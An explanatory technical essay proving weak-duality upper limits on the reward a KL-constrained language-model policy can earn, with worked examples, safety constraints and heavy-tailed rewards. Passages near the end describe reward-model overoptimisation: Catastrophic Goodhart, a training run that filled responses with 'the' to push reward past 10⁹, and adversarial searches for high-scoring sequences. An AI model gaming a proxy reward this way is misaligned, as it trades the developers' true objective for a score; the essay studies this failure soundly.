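# Weak duality as an upper limit on reward-model optimisation, and what non-convex neural training does to it

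## Reward-model optimisation, weak duality and what counts as a certificate

Weak duality is a theorem of mathematical optimisation. For any problem of maximising a quantity under constraints, it gives upper limits that no permitted solution can exceed, even when nobody can find the best solution. Training a language model against a reward model is such a problem. A reward model is a trained network that scores responses, and its scores stand in for what the developers want. The usual constraint limits how far training may move the language model from its starting point. Weak duality then gives an upper limit on the score that any permitted training could reach.

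The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Developers first fine-tune the model with supervised learning, then fit a reward model to human preferences, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the reward while a penalty discourages drift. Drift matters because the reward model is only a proxy for the true objective. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that optimising an inaccurate reward on its own often worsens performance on the true objective.

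### Policies, rewards and drift

A policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reference model, π0, is the policy before reward optimisation starts. The reward model, r, scores each response. The true reward is what the developers would maximise if they could measure it.

Suppose there is only one prompt, with two possible responses, A and B. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and the reference model produces B with probability 0.2. A policy is determined by its probability p of producing B, which is also its expected reward.

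The standard measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, taken over the policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)], summed over responses y.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For p = 0.5, response A contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.235 and response B contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.458, so the divergence is 0.223 nats. The divergence is zero only when the policy equals the reference model. It is infinite when the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026), so a finite limit on KL restricts the policy to responses the reference model can produce.

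Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, state the constrained problem in its plainest form:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ε.

E_π[r] is the expected reward under the policy, and ε is the KL budget. With many prompts, both are also averaged over prompts.

Other constraints take the same form. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a second network to score how harmful a response is, and require the expected score to stay below a threshold. Huang and colleagues allow several safety scores and require the trained policy to beat the reference model on each by a set margin. Both groups also subtract a KL penalty with a fixed weight from the reward, whereas the plain problem would impose a KL budget.

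### The Lagrangian and a two-line proof

The Lagrangian turns a constraint into a price. For the KL budget it is

L(π, β) = E_π[r] + β(ε − KL(π ‖ π0)), with β ≥ 0.

The bracket is the slack, the unused part of the budget. The multiplier β is the amount a policy gains for each nat under budget and loses for each nat over it. Each further constraint would add a slack term with its own multiplier λ.

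The dual function D(β) is the global maximum of L(π, β) over all candidate policies at a fixed β. The search for this maximum, called the inner maximisation, includes policies that break the budget. The textbook appendix *A.6 Lagrange Duality* makes the same point, but it treats minimisation, so its inequalities are reversed.

Suppose now that π satisfies the constraint and β is not negative. Then:

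E_π[r] ≤ E_π[r] + β(ε − KL(π ‖ π0)) = L(π, β), because the slack is at least zero;

L(π, β) ≤ D(β), because D(β) is the largest value that L takes at this β.

So every permitted policy scores at most D(β), whatever β is, and the constrained optimum does too. That is weak duality.

The table works this through for the two-response example with a budget of 0.25 nats and β = 1. Figures are rounded.

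| Probability of B (also the expected reward) | KL from π0, in nats | Lagrangian at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.200 (reference model) | 0 | 0.450 |
| 0.405 | 0.109 | 0.545 |
| 0.500 | 0.223 | 0.527 |
| 0.519 | 0.250 | 0.519 |
| 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.468 |
| 0.900 | 1.146 | 0.004 |

The Lagrangian's maximum value is 0.545, so D(1) = 0.545, and no policy within the budget can score more. The best policy within the budget uses all of it and scores 0.519. The Lagrangian reaches its maximum at a different policy, with p = 0.405. Huang and colleagues note that maximising the Lagrangian at an arbitrary multiplier need not produce the constrained optimum, but the maximum value is still a valid upper limit. A better multiplier gives a tighter limit, and at β = 0.68 the dual value falls to 0.519.

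The proof does not require the problem to be convex. A maximisation is convex, roughly, when a blend of two permitted candidates is also permitted and scores at least the corresponding average of their scores. Training a neural network's weights is not convex, since averaging two good sets of weights can give a bad network. Bertsekas (2015), in *Convex Optimization Models*, proves weak duality with no convexity assumption on the objective, the constraints or the set of candidates. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, write that it "always holds (for convex and nonconvex problems)". Minimising D over the multiplier β is also still a convex problem, because the Lagrangian at each policy is a straight line in β and the upper envelope of straight lines is convex. The lowest dual value is therefore easy to find if D can be evaluated, but evaluating D is the hard part when the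 original problem is non-convex.

### Strong duality and the duality gap

Convexity does affect how close the limit is to the constrained optimum. The duality gap is the lowest dual value minus the constrained optimum. Weak duality means this gap is never negative, and strong duality means it is zero. Strong duality usually holds for convex problems under a mild extra requirement. The best-known such requirement, Slater's condition, is that at least one candidate satisfies the constraints strictly.

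Strong duality holds for the KL-budget problem when the candidates are all possible policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues observe that the problem is then convex and that the reference model, with zero KL, lies strictly inside any positive budget. Weak duality is enough to make their limit apply to every alignment algorithm, even one that never optimises the penalised objective, although they credit strong duality for this. Strong duality adds that the limit is attainable, so if an algorithm falls short of it, another policy within the same budget earns more reward.

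A duality gap can open when the set of candidate models is not convex. Suppose the developer in the example above can deploy only two finished models, one with p = 0.2 and one with p = 0.9. The second is far over budget, so the constrained optimum is 0.2. The dual function is the larger of 0.2 + 0.25β and 0.9 − 0.896β. Its minimum is 0.353, at β ≈ 0.61, which is a valid upper limit but exceeds the optimum by 0.153. A lottery that deployed the second model about 22% of the time, and the first otherwise, would use 0.25 nats on average and achieve an average reward of 0.353. The limit is loose because the dual allows for this lottery, which is not available to the developer.

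A non-convex problem can have a duality gap, but it doesn't have to. *A.6 Lagrange Duality* gives the example of a non-convex quadratic function over a ball, where strong duality holds. Bertsekas describes a broader class of problems, which split into many separate terms linked only by a few shared constraints. Under reasonable assumptions, the gap in these problems stays bounded while the optimum grows with the number of terms, so the relative gap shrinks towards zero. A policy with an independent rule for each prompt would have this structure, but a network that uses the same weights for every prompt does not, so the result does not directly apply to it.

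### A bracket around the optimum

A training run also gives a lower limit on the constrained optimum. If it produces a permitted policy with expected reward 0.5, the optimum is at least 0.5. But the run cannot rule out a better policy, however long it is or however good the optimiser. A dual value rules out any permitted policy whose expected reward is above that value. In the example, the policy with p = 0.5 and the multiplier β = 1 place the optimum between 0.5 and 0.545, and β = 0.68 narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.519. *A.6 Lagrange Duality* notes that such an interval gives an optimiser a principled rule for stopping once the two ends are close enough that further training isn't worthwhile.

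A wide bracket is harder to interpret, because the policy may be poor, the multiplier may be badly chosen, or the problem may have a duality gap that no multiplier can close. Optimisation software often reports the bracket's width as the "duality gap", which is easy to confuse with the duality gap of the problem itself.

Loose limits are still useful in other fields. Branch-and-bound, a standard method for problems with whole-number variables, discards a region of candidates when the limit on that region is no better than a solution already found. Bertsekas explains that these limits often come from weak duality, and that any non-negative multipliers give a valid limit, even if they are not optimal. The method works despite a duality gap, as long as the limits are valid.

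### Four conditions for a certificate

A certificate is an upper limit that someone else can check without trusting the training run. Boyd and colleagues give the example of dividing n objects into two groups with the smallest total penalty, where a matrix W holds the penalty for each pairing. There are 2ⁿ divisions, too many to try. Weak duality shows that no division has a total penalty below n times the smallest eigenvalue of W. A sceptic can verify this limit by computing one eigenvalue, without knowing how anyone searched for a good division.

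A dual value for a trained language model counts as a certificate only if the inner maximisation finds the global maximum, any estimation error makes the value too high, the trained policy satisfies the constraint, and the value bounds the score that matters.

A search that stops short of the global maximum returns too low a number, which may then fail to be an upper limit. In the example at β = 1, a search that never left the reference model would return 0.45, but the permitted policy with p = 0.5 achieves a higher value. This is a practical risk because constrained training typically alternates between approximately improving the policy at fixed multipliers and adjusting the multipliers, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes. The Lagrangian value logged during such a run is that of the current policy, so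 it is not guaranteed to be an upper limit. When the problem includes a KL term, a closed formula gives the maximum over all possible policies without a search, but there is generally no such formula for the maximum over network weights.

Even an exact formula involves an average over every response the reference model could give, which in practice has to be estimated from samples. Suppose an auditor draws five responses in the two-response example. With probability 0.8⁵, about a third, all five are A. The auditor would then estimate that every response scores 0 and that the limit at β = 1 is 0.25, half of what a permitted policy achieves. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that their estimator of the best attainable reward converges to the right value as the sample grows, but this does not determine whether the estimate from a finite sample is too high or too low. A certificate needs an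 estimate that is too low only with a small, stated probability.

Weak duality bounds only the scores of permitted policies. The policy with p = 0.6 can score above D(1) = 0.545 because its KL of 0.382 nats exceeds the budget of 0.25. Real training runs can also exceed their budget. In the experiments of *GOPO* (2026), which compare two training methods across model sizes, training stops at the first checkpoint whose KL from the reference model reaches or exceeds a preset value. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the chosen checkpoint may be slightly over the budget. For constraints on harmfulness, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that Lagrangian training guarantees the constraint only on average, and that the parameters of a large model cannot be averaged to obtain a single compliant policy.

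If a policy exceeds the KL budget by a known amount, the upper limit on its reward can be corrected. Boyd and colleagues apply weak duality to a problem with altered constraints, and for the KL budget their argument means that δ extra nats raise the limit by βδ. The policy with p = 0.6 exceeds the budget by 0.132 nats, so its limit at β = 1 is 0.677, and its reward is within that limit. The auditor then needs a trustworthy upper limit on the trained policy's KL, which is itself estimated from samples.

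In the formulations of Chittepu and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, the objective is reward minus a KL penalty, so the dual value limits that difference. A limit on reward alone requires adding the penalty back. The limit also applies only to average reward, so a single response can still score 1 when the limit is 0.519. The larger problem is that the reward model may differ from the true reward, and the dual value does not reflect the difference. If the true reward for response B were 2, the policy with p = 0.5 would earn a true reward of 1, well above every limit in the example. If it were −1, the same policy would earn −0.5.

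## Proof: the upper limit for every policy within a KL budget

When the constraint is a KL budget, nobody has to search for the inner maximum, because it has a closed formula. Write Z(β) for the reference model's average of exp(r/β), a quantity known as the partition function. Then, for every β above 0, every policy π whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ βε + β ln Z(β), where Z(β) = E_π0[exp(r/β)].

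The right-hand side is the dual function D(β). It depends on the budget, the multiplier, the reward model and the reference model, but not on the policy, so anyone who can compute Z(β) can calculate the limit before training.

### The proof

The limit comes from an inequality in probability theory that carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan, and sometimes that of Gibbs. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states it in general form. For any function f of the response for which E_π0[exp(f)] is finite, and for any distribution π,

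E_π[f] − KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ln E_π0[exp(f)].

Setting f = r/β and multiplying through by β almost gives the limit. The inequality itself has a short proof, which *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors and the Moments* (2025) gives for a general f and Chittepu and colleagues give for language models:

1. Reweight the reference model by exp(r/β) to get a new policy, π_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(β). Dividing by Z(β) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
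2. Take logarithms: ln[π_β(y)/π0(y)] = r(y)/β − ln Z(β).
3. For any policy π, average ln[π(y)/π_β(y)] over the policy's own responses. By step 2, KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π0) − E_π[r]/β + ln Z(β).
4. KL divergence is never negative. This follows from ln t ≤ t − 1 with t = π_β(y)/π(y), averaged over π. So the right-hand side of step 3 is at least zero, and rearranging gives E_π[r] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π0) + β ln Z(β).
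5. If π is within budget, KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ε, and the limit follows.

Many derivations, such as the one in *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018), instead differentiate the Lagrangian and set the result to zero. This gives the same π_β, but a separate concavity argument is needed to show that it is the global maximum. The five steps avoid that argument by comparing π_β directly with every other policy.

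They also show exactly how far any given policy falls short of the limit:

D(β) − E_π[r] = β(ε − KL(π ‖ π0)) + β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term measures the unused budget, and the second measures how far the policy is from the reweighted reference model, π_β. In the earlier two-response example, with a budget of 0.25 nats and β = 1, the policy that produces B half the time scores 0.5 against a limit of 0.545. The unused budget accounts for 0.027 of the 0.045 shortfall, and the difference from π_β accounts for the remaining 0.018 or so.

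The only condition is that Z(β) is finite. If Z(β) is infinite, the limit at that β is also infinite, so it still holds but is useless. This can happen when the reward is unbounded and has heavy tails, but not when it has a fixed maximum.

### Why the best β makes the limit exact

The shortfall is zero when both of its terms are zero. The second term is zero only when π = π_β, and the first is then zero if KL(π_β ‖ π0) = ε. So if some β meets this condition, the reweighted reference model π_β is within budget and its score equals the limit. It is therefore an optimal policy within the budget, and the upper limit cannot be lowered. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also describes the solution of the constrained problem as the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), with β chosen so that the KL equals the budget.

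This β is easy to find by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing it. The slope of D(β) is ε − KL(π_β ‖ π0), the budget that the reweighted policy leaves unused. The slope never falls as β rises, because its derivative is the variance of the reward under π_β divided by β³. So β is too low if the reweighted policy is over budget and too high if it is under budget. Chittepu and colleagues use the same kind of search for the multiplier on their harmfulness constraint.

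Suppose the KL budget is 1 nat, the reward model scores every response either 0 or 1, and a response from the reference model scores 1 with probability 0.01. The partition function is then Z(β) = 0.99 + 0.01 exp(1/β).

| β | Z(β) | Upper limit at 1 nat | Expected reward of π_β | KL of π_β, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 221.25 | 0.640 | 0.996 | 4.556 |
| 0.25 | 1.536 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.993 |
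| 0.5 | 1.064 | 0.531 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 1.017 | 1.017 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

All four limits are valid, but the limit at β = 1 is useless because no response can score above 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty on drift is too small, and the reweighted policy uses more than four times the budget. The penalty at β = 0.5 is so large that most of the budget is left over.

The true optimum is also easy to compute here. The way to score 1 with probability p at the smallest KL divergence from the reference model is to scale up the probabilities of all the responses that score 1 by the same factor. The divergence is then p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99) nats. This equals 1 nat at p ≈ 0.357, which matches the limit at β = 0.25 to within 0.0001. A budget of 1 nat therefore lets a policy produce these rare responses about 36 times as often as the reference model does.

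An exception arises when the budget is larger than the highest reward requires. Earning a reward of 1 every time takes a KL of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With a budget of 6 nats, no β makes the reweighted policy use the whole budget, so the limit keeps falling towards 1, the highest possible reward, as β approaches 0. *ARES* (2025), which trains models to adjust how long they reason, includes the same exception in its duality result, where the optimal policy uses the whole KL budget unless the multiplier is at its boundary.

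### Averaging over prompts

A language model answers many prompts, and each prompt x has its own partition function Z_x(β). Steps 1 to 4 hold for each prompt separately. Averaging the result of step 4 over prompts, and then applying the budget to the average KL, gives

E_x E_π[r] ≤ βε + β E_x[ln Z_x(β)].

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg et al., 2018) used this formula to train simulated robots, with the robot's state in place of the prompt. It used a hard KL budget instead of a fixed penalty because the relative scale of rewards and KL is arbitrary, which makes a penalty weight hard to set. In operations research, *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) had already given an equivalent reduction, from a worst case over all distributions within a KL budget to a single convex minimisation.

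The prompts share one budget, so they share one β. At the optimum, a small increase in KL raises expected reward at the same rate on every prompt, so the policy moves further from the reference model on prompts where doing so gains more reward. Suppose half the prompts are hard, with a 0.01 chance of a reward of 1 under the reference model, and half are easy, with a 0.5 chance. With a separate budget of 1 nat for each prompt, the highest expected reward is 0.357 on the hard prompts and 1 on the easy ones, an average of 0.679. With a shared budget averaging 1 nat per prompt, the highest average is 0.717. The best policy then uses about 1.37 nats on each hard prompt and 0.63 on each easy one, with expected rewards of 0.446 and 0.988.

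The limit above takes a logarithm for each prompt and then averages over prompts. If an auditor instead pools all the responses, averages exp(r/β) over them and takes one logarithm at the end, the result is still an upper limit, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, but it can be much looser. In the example, the lowest pooled limit is 0.919, against a true optimum of 0.717. The pooled limit is looser because it also allows the mix of prompts to change, so a high score could come from answering mostly easy ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues draw a similar distinction between their method, which changes only the choice of action in each state, and relative entropy policy search, an older method that optimises over states and actions jointly.

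Pooling causes a second problem with reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves every comparison between two responses unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine these constants. In the correct formula, the constants shift the limit and every policy's score by the same amount, so they do not affect the limit on the gain over the reference model. They can change that limit in the pooled formula because they do not cancel there.

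### Why the limit covers every neural network

The proof assumes only that π assigns probabilities to responses and that its KL from the reference model is at most ε. It therefore applies to a neural network with any weights that keep it within this KL budget. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, write Π_θ ⊂ Π, where Π_θ is the set of policies that a network can express and Π is the set of all policies. Under the same KL budget, the highest score in Π_θ cannot exceed the highest score in Π.

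Non-convexity therefore does not affect whether the limit is valid. The maximisation behind Z(β) runs over all distributions, where the problem is convex and the solution is known. The limit holds even though the set of network policies may have a complicated shape and the optimiser may stop at a poor solution. The formula does not depend on the number of layers, the learning rate or the training algorithm. A larger network or a better optimiser can bring the score closer to the limit but not above it.

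Non-convexity can affect whether a network reaches the limit. The network may be unable to express the reweighted policy π_β. Zhang and colleagues designed their algorithm around this difficulty. At each update, it finds the best policy in Π, which the training code may be unable to evaluate or sample from, and then fits the network to that policy as closely as possible. Any error in the fit lowers the network's score but does not change the limit.

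In the earlier example with two finished models, the best permitted score was 0.2, and the dual over those two models gave a valid upper limit of 0.353. The closed formula is easier to compute and also gives a valid limit, but that limit is looser, at 0.519, because the formula allows every distribution.

The argument also covers procedures that involve no training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply their limit to best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In the 0-or-1 example, best-of-43 earns a 1 with probability 1 − 0.99⁴³ ≈ 0.351, which is below the limit of 0.357. Its KL from the reference model is 0.974 nats. No policy with that KL can earn a higher average reward, because choosing at random among equally good responses multiplies their reference probabilities by a common factor.

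The standard formula for the KL of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives 2.78 nats for N = 43, so an auditor who used it would conclude that best-of-43 was far over budget. Mroueh proves that this formula is an upper limit on the KL under fairly general conditions. It is loose in this example because so many responses tie.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, explain why a formula over all distributions can be better than a search through examples. They want robots to cope with any physical environment within a KL budget of the training simulator, so they need a lower limit on performance. Applying the same inequality to the negative of the reward gives that limit. Testing a finite set of altered environments can miss the worst one, but the dual formula covers every environment within the budget using one scalar multiplier.

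The limit depends on the setting in which Z(β) was computed. It changes with the reward model, the reference model and the mix of prompts. It also changes with the reference model's sampling temperature, which alters that model's probabilities. In robotics, a new policy also leads the robot into different states. Zhang and colleagues hold the distribution of states fixed while solving for each update, so their formula describes one small step of training rather than the whole run. Latham and Moharrami treat a complete response as a single action, so the response has no influence on which prompt comes up, and the formula covers the entire change from the reference model to the final policy.

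### Adding constraints on other scores

Suppose the policy must also keep the average of a second score c, such as harmfulness, at or below a threshold τ. Give this constraint its own multiplier λ ≥ 0. Applying the inequality to r − λc instead of r, and then using the fact that λ(τ − E_π[c]) is at least zero for a permitted policy, gives

E_π[r] ≤ βε + λτ + β ln E_π0[exp((r − λc)/β)].

With many prompts, the last term becomes an average of logarithms, as before. Zhang and colleagues derive this form for a KL budget and one cost limit, and note that each further constraint adds another multiplier. If the second score must instead stay above a minimum, as in Latham and Moharrami's problem, the signs flip, so the exponent contains r + λc and λ times the minimum is subtracted from the upper limit. Latham and Moharrami, like Chittepu and colleagues, use a fixed KL penalty coefficient, so their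 dual has no βε term and gives an upper limit on reward minus the KL penalty.

In the 0-or-1 example, suppose that half of the responses that score 1 are harmful, so the reference model produces a harmful response with probability 0.005, and that a new rule caps this probability at 0.05 for any policy. Setting λ = 0 ignores the rule and gives the old limit of 0.357, which is still valid. A rough guess of β = 0.25 and λ = 0.2 lowers the limit to 0.342, and the best choice, near β = 0.225 and λ = 0.39, lowers it to 0.334. A permitted policy reaches this limit by scoring 1 with a harmless response with probability 0.284 and with a harmful one with probability 0.05. The rule therefore lowers the highest achievable expected reward by only about 0.023, even though the optimum without the rule produces a harmful response nearly 18% of the time.

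With the extra constraint, the limit is exact at the best multipliers only if strong duality holds. Zhang and colleagues establish strong duality by assuming that the starting policy already satisfies the cost limit. That policy has zero KL, so it lies strictly inside the KL budget, which is enough for Slater's condition because the cost constraint is linear. Without assuming that the reference model meets the minimum, Latham and Moharrami test whether the policy that always returns the response with the highest estimated second score clears the minimum by more than the possible estimation error. This test works for a KL penalty, but under a KL budget that policy could be over budget, so passing the test would not guarantee that any policy within the budget meets the minimum.

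Thresholds have the same problem as pooled averages. Latham and Moharrami warn that a minimum for a score learned from comparisons has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the score's zero point. Requiring the policy to improve on the reference model by a set amount avoids this problem.

The inequality holds for any function of the response, so a KL budget also limits scores that are not constrained directly. *ARES* applies the inequality to reasoning length and concludes that a policy cannot lengthen its reasoning arbitrarily without increasing its KL divergence. In the example, applying it to harmfulness shows that no policy within 1 nat can produce harmful responses more than about 30.4% of the time, whatever reward it was trained on.

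### The optimal gain as a Jeffreys divergence and as a covariance

The dual function limits reward at a chosen budget. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, at Apple, start from a chosen β and ask how much reward the best policy at that price gains over the reference model. Their answer is an exact identity:

E_π_β[r] − E_π0[r] = β [KL(π_β ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π_β)].

The sum of the two KL divergences in square brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. To prove the identity, we rearrange step 2 above as r(y) = β ln[π_β(y)/π0(y)] + β ln Z(β). Averaging this over responses from π_β gives β KL(π_β ‖ π0) + β ln Z(β), and averaging it over responses from π0 gives −β KL(π0 ‖ π_β) + β ln Z(β). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels β ln Z(β) and leaves the identity. In the 0-or-1 example at β = 0.25, the two divergences are 0.993 and 0.389 nats. Their sum times 0.25 is 0.345, which is the rise in expected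 reward from 0.01 to 0.355.

Earlier results, including Mroueh's, bounded the gain by a multiple of the square root of the KL and needed assumptions about the reward's distribution. The Jeffreys identity needs no such assumptions, but it applies only to π_β. The gain at a given β is an upper limit only for policies whose KL is no greater than that of π_β. At β = 0.5 the optimal gain is 0.059, yet a policy that gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 has a KL of 0.78 nats, which is within the 1-nat budget, and gains 0.29. Even a badly trained model can beat the optimal gain at its own penalty weight β by having a larger KL than π_β. A fair comparison therefore uses the optimal policy with the same KL as the trained model, rather than the one with the same β. Varying β traces out the whole reward–KL frontier, since the expected reward and KL of π_β give one point for each value.

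The Jeffreys form has a practical drawback, because computing it seems to require samples from π_β, which nobody has. Monteiro Paes and colleagues solve this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

E_π_β[r] − E_π0[r] = Cov_π0(r, exp(r/β)/Z(β)).

The second quantity in the covariance is π_β(y)/π0(y), the factor by which the optimal policy scales up each response's probability. These factors average 1 under the reference model, so the covariance measures how strongly the scaling favours high rewards. In the example at β = 0.25, responses that score 1 become 35.5 times as likely and the rest 0.65 times as likely. The covariance is 0.01 × 35.5 − 0.01, which is again 0.345. All of these quantities can be calculated from the reference model and its scores, although estimating them from a finite sample introduces error.

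The covariance also predicts how optimising r changes a different score, if that score replaces r in the first position and r stays in the exponent. In the example with harmful responses, their probability rises from 0.005 to 0.178 at β = 0.25. This prediction applies only to the policy that maximises r with this KL penalty. The upper limit on the probability over all policies within 1 nat is 0.304, and a policy trained on some other reward could come close to it.

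## Proof: how reward tails and the choice of constraint change the limit

The upper limit βε + β ln Z(β) depends on the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and a few very high rewards can dominate that average. The reward's upper tail, which describes how rare such rewards are under the reference model, therefore determines how fast the limit grows with the KL budget and whether it is finite.

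### The square-root limit for sub-Gaussian rewards

Let μ be the reference model's expected reward. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number s,

ln E_π0[exp(s(r − μ))] ≤ s²σ²/2.

Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting s = 1/β gives β ln Z(β) ≤ μ + σ²/(2β), so every policy within the budget satisfies

E_π[r] − μ ≤ βε + σ²/(2β).

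The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2ε), where the two terms are equal. Their sum is then the limit that Mroueh derives for language models:

E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ²ε).

For a normal reward with σ = 1 and a budget of 2 nats, the best β is 0.5, both terms equal 1, and the limit on the gain is 2. The reweighted reference model reaches this limit, because multiplying a normal density by exp(2r) raises its mean by 2, at a KL of 2²/2 = 2 nats.

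For other distributions, σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Take the 0-or-1 reward from the previous section, where the reference model scores 1 with probability 0.01 and the best policy within 1 nat gains 0.347. The standard deviation is 0.0995. Using it as σ gives a supposed limit of 0.141, less than half of that policy's gain. The smallest valid σ is about 0.327, which gives a limit of 0.462. If an auditor knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma allows σ = 0.5, which gives 0.707. Mroueh calls σ² a variance, so it is easy to mistake σ for the standard deviation.

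With many prompts, the condition must hold for each prompt separately. If σ differs between prompts, the same derivation works with the average of σ² over prompts.

Some rewards have a tail that is too heavy for the sub-Gaussian condition but still falls exponentially. The sub-gamma condition covers them by adding a scale c, and requires the logarithm above to be at most s²σ²/(2(1 − cs)) for s between 0 and 1/c. Choosing β = c + σ/√(2ε) then gives a looser limit:

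E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ²ε) + cε.

An exponentially distributed reward with mean 1 satisfies this with σ = 1 and c = 1. At 2 nats the limit on its gain is 4, and the best policy gains 3.51. A normal reward with the same variance allows a gain of only 2.

Since σ and c depend only on the reward model and the reference model, no training algorithm can exceed these limits. Mroueh observes that the way to raise them is to start from a reference model whose rewards have a heavier tail.

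Mroueh proves a second limit on the gain, √(2σ_π² KL(π0 ‖ π)), which swaps the two policies in the KL and applies if the trained policy's rewards are also sub-Gaussian, with parameter σ_π. Suppose rewards are normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 under the trained policy. If the policies differ only in how often they produce each score, the original limit is 2.15 and the second is 2.10. The second is tighter here, but nobody can compute it before training.

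### Heavy tails make the limit infinite

A reward has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−sx) for every positive s. Z(β) and the dual function are then infinite for every β. No proof could give a finite limit here, because policies with almost no KL divergence can earn arbitrarily high expected reward, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows.

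Their construction starts from a reference model with mean reward 0 and picks a target gain c and a high threshold t:

1. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor. Scale the remaining responses down to compensate.
2. The boosted responses each score more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) × t = c to the expected reward. The change to the other responses becomes negligible as t grows.
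3. The KL is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(r > t)), where P is the probability under the reference model. With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(r > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL shrinks to zero.

Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is only 0.75.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL, in nats | Gain in expected reward |
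|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.151 | 15 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 15 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00005 | 1,500 |

A language model writes one token at a time, but the score depends only on the finished text, so Kwa and colleagues can turn any such reweighting of whole responses into a rule for choosing the next token. They also prove the converse for light tails, that a bounded KL implies a bounded gain and that the gain goes to zero as the KL does.

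The paper names the failure after the case where the reward model's error has the heavy tail, so the score grows without limit while the true reward stays at the reference model's level. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the paper proves that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They also produced the failure in training, using Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". An automatic controller adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. The responses filled up with "the", and the reward passed 10⁹. They point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

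### Finite response sets

Responses in that experiment had at most 256 tokens, so there were finitely many possible responses and their reward had a maximum. The same is true of any model with a maximum response length. Strictly speaking, the reward of such a model's responses therefore cannot be heavy-tailed, and both Z(β) and the limit are always finite.

A finite limit may still be useless. Suppose one response has a reward of a million and a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, and every other response scores 0. Raising a response's probability from q to p adds roughly p ln(p/q) nats of KL divergence, which for a fixed p grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. One nat is therefore enough to produce this response 1.56% of the time, for an expected reward of about 15,600. The limit correctly allows for that policy, even though no realistic number of samples from the reference model would be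 likely to include the response.

Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. A developer can also cap the reward, which guarantees a usable limit, but the limit then applies to the capped reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can distort the objective, for instance by removing a trading system's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

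### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia scores looked normally distributed. The Starling result was ambiguous because the scores had one outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light tail. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B, a more realistic reference model, and these scores were close to normal.

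Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the paper also reports an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026. The paper's printed sums contain two sign errors, but these totals are right if the base reward is −0.33. For the same KL, a policy could restrict itself to the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses and gain far more.

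This is good evidence that the search found no response with a reward high enough to offset its low probability. A single response that improbable would need a reward of about 670 to add even 1 to Z(β) at β = 0.5. But a search gives only a lower limit on the highest reward, and this one could not cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

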